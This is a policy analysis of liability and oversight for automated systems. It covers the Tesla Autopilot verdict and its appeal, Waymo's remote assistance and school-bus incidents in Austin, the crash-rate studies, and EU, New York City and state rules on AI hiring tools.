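Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the plaintiffs argued the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, and because it did too little to check that they were paying attention. Tesla's own software gives good support to the first argument. If the car capped its speed at 45 mph because it was not on a highway, it evidently could tell a highway from a country road, and Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autopilot from steering there.

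The 23 strikeouts support the second. After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and he was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla had recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Similarly, Uber had filmed its operators but seldom looked at the footage. Both companies had designed the monitoring task and had evidence that someone was not doing it, but let that person continue.

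The argument about marketing is weaker for McGee, though it may matter for other drivers. Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk, and he said Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. He thought he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands. At most, these videos help to explain why he trusted the car not to hit a parked car even though he knew it would miss a stop sign.

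Warnings also don't help people outside the car, such as Benavides Leon, protect themselves, whereas a driver who ignores a warning has at least had that chance. According to Marquette University Law School, hers was the first such case against Tesla in which the victim was not in the Tesla.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised nothing new (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It also objects that the jury should not have heard about Musk's statements or other Autopilot accidents.

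Much of the dispute concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. But Tesla's 33 per cent share measures how much it contributed to the harm, not how badly it behaved. A company could contribute little to an accident through conduct that deserved punishment. Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla's conduct did.

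Tesla's argument about the amount of punitive damages is stronger. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensation awarded against the company itself, which would be about $128 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to apply a cap of three times compensation if it upholds Tesla's liability, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court instead tripled the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would fall below it. Using Tesla's figure would therefore cut the award by about $72 million.

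*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs told the court the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that product liability gives companies a reason to build safer products. On 9 November Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict, blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court did not appear to have ruled by early December.

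The decision will affect other cases. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this one, and dozens of similar cases are in the courts, according to Electrek (2026). If the Eleventh Circuit only reduces the punitive damages, plaintiffs in those cases can still argue that Tesla should pay a share. A ruling that McGee was the sole cause would help Tesla much more, because the driver of a Level 2 car that hits something in plain view has nearly always failed to watch the road.

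## Driverless taxis and the remote staff who advise them

A driverless taxi has no driver whom the police could charge for failing to watch the road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet and the largest operator of such taxis in the United States, writes the driving software, owns the cars and sells the rides, so it is both vendor and deployer. Its cars operate at Level 4, within a set area and under set conditions. Responsibility should be easier to place here than in the Florida crash, where a jury had to divide it between a driver and a car maker. But remote staff still help the cars with some decisions, and outsiders learn very little about that help.

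### How a car asks for help

The industry calls this help remote assistance, and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how it works. Suppose a taxi reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends a question to an agent, who can watch live video from its outside cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D model of what the software has detected. The agent replies that the cones close the right lane. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car which lane to use or propose a path.

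The software keeps processing sensor data while it waits for an answer, and it can follow or reject the advice it receives. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stays where it is, and a roadside team may have to drive it away. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

The agent does not steer or brake, and she is not watching the car before its question arrives. Uber's test driver had to stay alert through long stretches of uneventful driving, whereas the agent has to make sense of an unfamiliar street from a screen. The time she can spend on each question depends partly on how many come in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving for every hour an agent works. If the cars ask for help once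 every 100 miles, an agent answers three or four questions an hour. If they ask every five miles, she answers 68 an hour and has less than a minute for each. Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help.

Requests for help can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm this. Hundreds of its taxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Some of the taxis were also blocking one another, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. When that happens, answering requests in the wrong order can make delays far longer than a shortage of agents alone would.

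### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs on a bus's side that tell drivers to stop. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped.

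An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, without a crash.

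Five human drivers therefore broke the same law, and until the answer arrived the Waymo had behaved better than four of them. Shepardson (2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, although the NTSB gives only the order of events.

The agent gave a wrong answer to a factual question, in daylight and clear weather. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, especially how much time and information the agent had. The NTSB has not yet published what the agent could see, how long they took to answer or how many other cars were waiting.

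The person who wrote the prompt may share the fault, because the prompt combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. The prompt also includes no warning that a "No" may send the car past children. Asking the two questions separately, with "cannot tell" as an option for each, would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding.

This agent worked in Michigan, though critics of Waymo's staffing have focused on its agents abroad. Connection delay is also an unlikely cause, because Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds in each direction for its American centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A heavy workload could have contributed, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed to judge that.

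The software accepted the answer even though it had already stopped for the bus. In an invented example, the software is 90 per cent sure that a bus's signals are on, and agents answer the question wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such buses, agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 with their signals on, and rightly answer "No" for 98 of the 100 with their signals off. So after a "No", the signals are on in 18 cases out of 116, or about 16 per cent. Waiting delays the car by a minute and a mistake could kill a child, so under the cost-loss rule for disaster warnings the car should stay where it is. A second agent who independently gave the same answer would bring the risk below 1 per cent. Whatever the real figures are, an answer that lets a car move needs more checking than one that keeps it still, and Waymo's engineers were the people who could build in that check.

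Waymo's description of remote assistance makes it hard for the company to blame the agent. If the software always has the final say, a wrong answer is only an input that it should have tested. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, calls the description a way for the industry to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says that a reported Waymo mishap involved exactly that. The agent in Michigan did much the same with the lights of a bus.

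On either view, Waymo remains responsible as long as it runs both the software and the remote assistance. Koopman's argument would matter more if an operator bought its software from one firm and got its remote staff from another, because each firm could then say the other was responsible.

Two months before the incident, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited the programme, including a visit of several days, and found that it followed an industry consortium's best practice. The audit covered training and procedures, so a programme can pass it and still send its agents a badly worded question.

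### A recall that did not end the problem

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses. It owns all the cars and carried out the recall by sending them new software, without bringing any into a garage. The company explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users will do. As a result, it sometimes classified a Waymo that was waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

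| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds in its own monitoring |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, listing 12 citations and no collisions |
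| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes the bus on East Oltorf Street |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The school district counted more cases than Waymo did. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had documented 19 by the time of the recall, including one in which a student was still crossing the street, and 24 by mid-January. In a November memo, the district said that five had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November about a fix. Those five were weak evidence against the fix, because the update was still reaching cars until 17 November, but that does not explain the January cases. On East Oltorf Street, the car had waited and requested help, so correcting how it reacted to a bus in its way might not have prevented what followed.

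The district wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests that it could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. By his own rough calculation, Waymo's record with school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers even before the fix. Human drivers set a low standard, as a survey cited by School Bus Fleet put illegal passes in the United States at about 39 million in a year.

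In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. The majority doesn't prove that either, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. For example, if 20 incidents occurred in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 40, the weekly rate fell by two-thirds even though most incidents came afterwards. The regulator keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. In *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

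That claim depends on how incidents are recorded. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because buses there carry cameras that film passing cars. In Atlanta, somebody had to witness the taxi passing the bus. A district without cameras could have the same problem and no record of it.

### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven declined to say how often their staff help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can judge how autonomous the cars are or whether there are enough remote staff, and the companies faced no penalty for withholding it.

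Much of the public argument has been about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce and need only a local driving licence. No other company in the inquiry uses agents abroad. Markey's office argues that rules of the road vary by place and that foreign driving tests don't cover American rules. That concern is reasonable when an agent has to propose a path through an intersection, but the question in Austin was whether a bus's signals were on, and answering that doesn't require a licence. Waymo says it also checks its agents' driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition.

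In the report, average one-way delays between the cars and remote staff ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was half a second. Research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established what delay makes remote advice dangerous. The difference between driving and advising matters most at Tesla, whose staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

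Every company assured Markey that its software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox said its cars would ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality", whereas Waymo said only that its system can reject suggestions. The Austin case shows that software that can reject bad advice may still follow it. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and says he is working on a bill.

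### A ticket for an empty car

A police officer who sees a driver pass a school bus stops her, tells her what she did and hands her a ticket. This procedure needs a driver, and San Francisco's police rules explicitly bar officers from using it for driverless cars, the Czech news site Volny reports. Officers could leave a parking ticket on an empty taxi, but had no equivalent for most moving offences. The city raised the problem in 2023.

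Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the offence, the time, the place and the number plate. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incident could have injured someone. A notice does not impose a fine or establish fault, but the DMV can respond by limiting where the cars drive or suspending the company's permit.

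Texas law makes the owner of the car or the holder of its permit responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated system is driving. The Texas DMV can also restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. Britain and Germany have also decided in advance who answers for self-driving cars.

The Texas rule makes Waymo responsible for what happened on East Oltorf Street, whether the agent or the software was at fault. The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to settle which it was before writing the ticket, but this means the ticket doesn't get anyone an explanation. Tickets are also a trivial expense for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, says that the school district's tickets cost $300 each, so 24 of them would come to $7,200.

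A California notice for the same incident would cost Waymo nothing directly, but it would go to an agency that could look at 24 such notices together and act on the pattern. The agency would, however, depend on Waymo to pass the notices on. A count of offences alone would also mislead, since most of the company's Austin tickets had nothing to do with buses, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Koopman proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous offences would take the cars off the road or bar them from certain situations. A person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost her licence, he says, while the state regulator took no visible action against Waymo.

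### The ambulance on Nueces Street

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin. Three people died and 15 were injured, according to the FBI. An ambulance on its way there found a driverless Waymo blocking Nueces Street and had to take another route. A police officer then got into the car and parked it in a garage. School Bus Fleet reports that the officer had to leave the scene of the shooting to do this. Between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m., firefighters reported up to five more Waymos in the way of emergency vehicles nearby, according to Volny. School Bus Fleet also reports that emergency workers have had to step in during at least six similar incidents.

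Neither account links a death to the detour. If a wounded man had died, his family would have had to prove that the direct route would have saved him. The ambulance's records could show how long the detour took, but doctors would have to say what difference a delay of, for example, 90 seconds made. Waymo must carry liability insurance, but that helps someone its car hits far more than someone waiting for an ambulance. The Texas rule might allow a ticket for obstructing the street, but that would not compensate the family.

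California's new rules are meant to prevent such delays. A company must answer a call from the emergency services within 30 seconds and get its cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an order. Clearing the area seems achievable when the cars can drive, but a stalled car may need a roadside team. An emergency that disrupts many cars at once also brings the remote staff more questions than usual, as the San Francisco blackout showed. The rules would therefore test whether a company has enough staff for such an emergency, even if it never discloses how many questions they answer.

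### How often the cars crash

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that injury crashes were 81 per cent lower.

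The main difficulty was deciding which incidents to count. Companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported.

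Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of those involved a Waymo driving with no one at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, which implies roughly 4 for human drivers. Waymo's cars were also 91 per cent less likely to rear-end another vehicle, so the advantage does not come only from other drivers' mistakes.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in some cities than the headline figure suggests. It had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo was not running driverless cars on them at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often travel empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. The mileage data come from Waymo, and the other companies publish too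 little to calculate their crash rates.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where the company would expect 11 from human drivers. If that estimate is right, luck alone would almost never produce zero. The newspaper also reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may be due to a federal rule change in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report many minor contacts.

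Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that they are probably quite a lot safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are allowed to run them today. Software changes are another reason for caution. The fault with school buses appeared in a release that came out eight months after the IIHS study period ended, despite tens of millions of safe miles with earlier versions.

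The safety record is also relevant to Waymo's refusal to stop during school-bus hours. If its passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, who crash about three times as often according to IIHS figures, a suspension could have caused more crashes than it prevented. One reader raised a similar objection with Koopman, asking whether rare failures are worth accepting if the cars save lives overall. But Austin is the only city in the study where Waymo had no measured advantage, and using safety drivers or routes that avoid school buses would not have required a suspension.

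## Audits, impact assessments and oversight duties before use

Waymo had been running the software release that led its cars to pass school buses on public roads for weeks before its engineers found the cause. Some laws try to catch faults earlier by making vendors or deployers examine a system before they use it on people, and in some cases every year after that. A bias audit measures whether a tool passes some groups at lower rates than others. In an impact assessment, the deployer writes down whom the system could harm and how it will address that harm. An oversight duty requires the deployer to appoint people to watch the system and correct it. The European Union also makes vendors assess their own products before sale.

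| Instrument | Who carries it out | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit, New York City | An independent auditor | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | Nothing under the audit law itself |
| Vendor's assessment, EU | The vendor, for hiring and emergency-call software | Regulators who ask for the file | The vendor may not sell the system until it complies |
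| Impact assessment, EU | The deployer, mainly if it is a public body | A regulator, and the public in summary | The deployer applies the remedies it planned |
| Oversight duty, EU | The vendor designs for it and the deployer staffs it | Regulators who inspect | A possible fine |

### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that evaluates emergency calls or decides which calls get help first. In Europe, both the warehouse retailer's software and prompts like Seattle's would be on the list.

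Article 9 requires the vendor to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and to test the system against metrics it chose in advance. Slurred speech is a foreseeable feature of emergency calls, so the vendor in the stroke example would have had to consider it. If it had not, the omission in its own file would be evidence against it.

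Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a late ambulance but short for hiring, where a pattern may take years to emerge. Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday, for example, covered rejections going back to 2017.

Vendors of hiring or emergency-call software assess their own compliance and sign a declaration before selling it. No outside body has to check their compliance before the sale, but a regulator can ask for the file later.

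Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, which Seattle's callers are never told.

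Under these two articles, a vendor may not sell a system that nobody can stop, and a deployer may not appoint an overseer who lacks authority, which limits how far each can blame the other. Their weakest provision is that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, since Green found that training did not remove this bias. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, although lack of time was the call-taker's main problem.

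Article 27 requires a public body or a private provider of public services to assess a system's impact before first using it. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Banks that score borrowers and some insurers must do the same. The deployer sends the result to a regulator, and public bodies also put a summary in an EU database. A European fire department would have to do this for prompts like Seattle's, which went live without the city's surveillance review. The retailer, whose software rejected 832 people for a single job, would not have to.

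The Act does not explicitly bar a deployer from using a system after a worrying assessment. Its fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover apply to breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, and national law sets the penalty for skipping an assessment. Each country also decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The fire department, which has the fullest duty to assess a system before use, may therefore face the smallest penalty for neglecting that duty.

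Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision significantly affected her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The data protection rule behind the SCHUFA case applies only where the outcome depends heavily on automation, but Article 86 also covers a decision that a recruiter made after weighing the score with other factors. It entitles her only to an explanation, so she would need other laws to have the decision changed or to get compensation.

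### Vehicles and the delay to December 2027

Most of these duties do not apply to cars because the EU already regulates them through type approval. A national authority must approve each type of vehicle, after tests, before the manufacturer can sell it. The AI Act leaves that system in place, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Makers of hiring software, by contrast, check their own compliance.

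The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products under certain EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). So as of December 2026, nobody in Europe can rely on Article 14, 26, 27 or 86 against an employer or a fire department.

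Systems already on the market when the duties start will have longer to comply. Under the Act as the EU first adopted it, they have to comply only after a significant change to their design, or by August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. The Omnibus kept this grace period and clarified its scope. The grace period gives vendors a reason to sell systems before the duties start and to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

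Vendors can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a decision that people make. The vendor makes that judgment itself and must document it. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so it would not cover the retailer's scoring software. It might cover the parser that copies CVs into a database, because the parser only moves text, even though the parser turned the applicant's nine years of experience into four. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

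### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, which makes its Local Law 144 the best available test of mandatory audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's main duties. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

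The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one. The law sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The retailer could therefore publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software.

Publishing the ratios could still help rejected applicants bring claims. Since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed claims based on disparate impact, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give an applicant the kind of figure that Mobley has spent years trying to get. The risk of such claims also gives an employer with a low ratio a strong reason not to publish, and the audit law makes it easy not to.

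The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The retailer's cut-off meets the first test, because it rejected 612 people without anyone reading their files. If the retailer instead sent every file to a recruiter and gave the software's score and the recruiter's rating equal weight, the tool would probably fall outside the law, because its score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. Its score might still determine the outcome in most cases, since the people tested by Wilson, Sim and colleagues followed biased recommendations closely even when they were free to ignore them.

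Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that the law does not cover its tool. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, ordinary job seekers have little chance of finding or using the documents that do exist.

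The city could reduce the uncertainty by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of why the law does or does not cover it. A false statement would then be a breach that an inspector could prove. The EU similarly requires vendors, though not employers, to document their reasons for claiming an exemption.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 116 audits in 44 reports. The city kept no public register, and some companies replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although, according to an industry report, more than 98 per cent use software to manage applications.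 The law would not cover all of that software.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. These low ratios are warning signs, but Gerchick and colleagues show that a good ratio in one of these reports means little.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audit leaves them out of the ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, at least some of this information was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far that could change a group's pass rate:

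s / (n + m) ≤ pass rate ≤ (s + m) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them passed, and m is the number whose group is unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, so the ratio is 0.8, which just meets the threshold. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's pass rate could be between 27 per cent (40 of 150) and 60 per cent (90 of 150), and the ratio between 0.53 and 1.2.

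Calculated this way, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Where an employer has too little data, the law allows test data instead. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so readers learn nothing about the software from such an audit. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Reports on HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in an audit, if any, came from the employer. Pooling can hide disparities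 in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics, and each employer may use a different cut-off.

The prescribed measure can also miss bias in who is accepted. For tools that score applicants, auditors report how many in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Of the retailer's 780 applicants who got past the knock-out questions, suppose 135 of the 300 in group A (45 per cent) and 255 of the 480 in group B (53 per cent) scored above the median. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, which would raise little concern. But the retailer accepted only the top 168 applicants, and the ratio of acceptance rates was 0.64.

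The law also leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An audit of the retailer's scoring model would not cover the knock-out questions or the recruiter's choices. An audit of the whole process would show how many people from each group got interviews, but not which step to repair. An auditor would need to report on each step and on the final result.

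Companies nonetheless described these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but they published their data and code so that others can check the results.

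### Who enforces the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it acts mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective, DLA Piper reports. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

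The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. The Comptroller does not enforce the law, so these remain suspected breaches.

The department had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample excluded companies that had published nothing. An employer that published an imperfect audit therefore faced more scrutiny than one that published none.

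Employers also have a financial incentive not to comply. One violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500, but if an employer believes it has a one in 100 chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $5,500. An audit with a bad ratio could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the suspected breaches fully. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, one of the firms that most often conduct these audits, expect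 the changes to bring more consistent enforcement. That may be true for employers that already publish their audits, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool that nobody has told them about, so a system that relies on complaints will keep missing employers that disclose nothing.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

State laws take other approaches, and several have changed recently. These are the main rules on hiring tools as of early December 2026.

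| State | Start date | Main requirements for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | 1 October 2025 | No discriminatory use of automated tools; employers keep records for four years |
| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, a right to opt out and a right to information |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice that the employer uses AI |
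| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Notice, an account of each adverse decision, correction of data and human review |

California's civil rights rules do not require an audit, but a court may consider as evidence whether an employer tested for bias and how well. *The Use Of AI In Interviewing, Hiring, And HR* (Braswell, 2026) explains that an employer may also be liable under the rules for a vendor's tool. These rules give employers a better incentive than New York's law does, because careful testing can help them in court. Workday has so far kept its test results secret, but a company that wants credit for its tests will find that hard to do.

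California's privacy rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so employers there also have a reason to emphasise the recruiter's role. According to Mondaq's *AI In Hiring*, separate rules have required some businesses to assess privacy risks since January 2026, with later deadlines for some systems. A newer California law, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires human involvement in dismissals and discipline from July 2027.

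Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported in June that the state's detailed rules on notices were still in draft.

Colorado's law has changed the most. A 2024 act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out risk assessments. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a court suspended enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In May, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement without the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls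 back on AI regulation* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies mostly on rights people can use after a decision. If the warehouse job were in Colorado, the retailer would have to tell the rejected applicant within 30 days what part the software played. She could ask for her data, have the four years corrected to nine, and ask for a person to reconsider her application. Discrimination law gave her no remedy for that mistake. The retailer would also have to keep relevant records for three years, and the vendor would have to tell the retailer about the software's known limitations.

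The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If one in ten of the retailer's 832 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 14 hours. For an employer with 360,000 applications, as Goldman Sachs had in 2025, the same assumptions give about 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three people. An employer of that size could argue that this is commercially unreasonable, but its applicants are also the least likely to have had a person look at their application in the first place.

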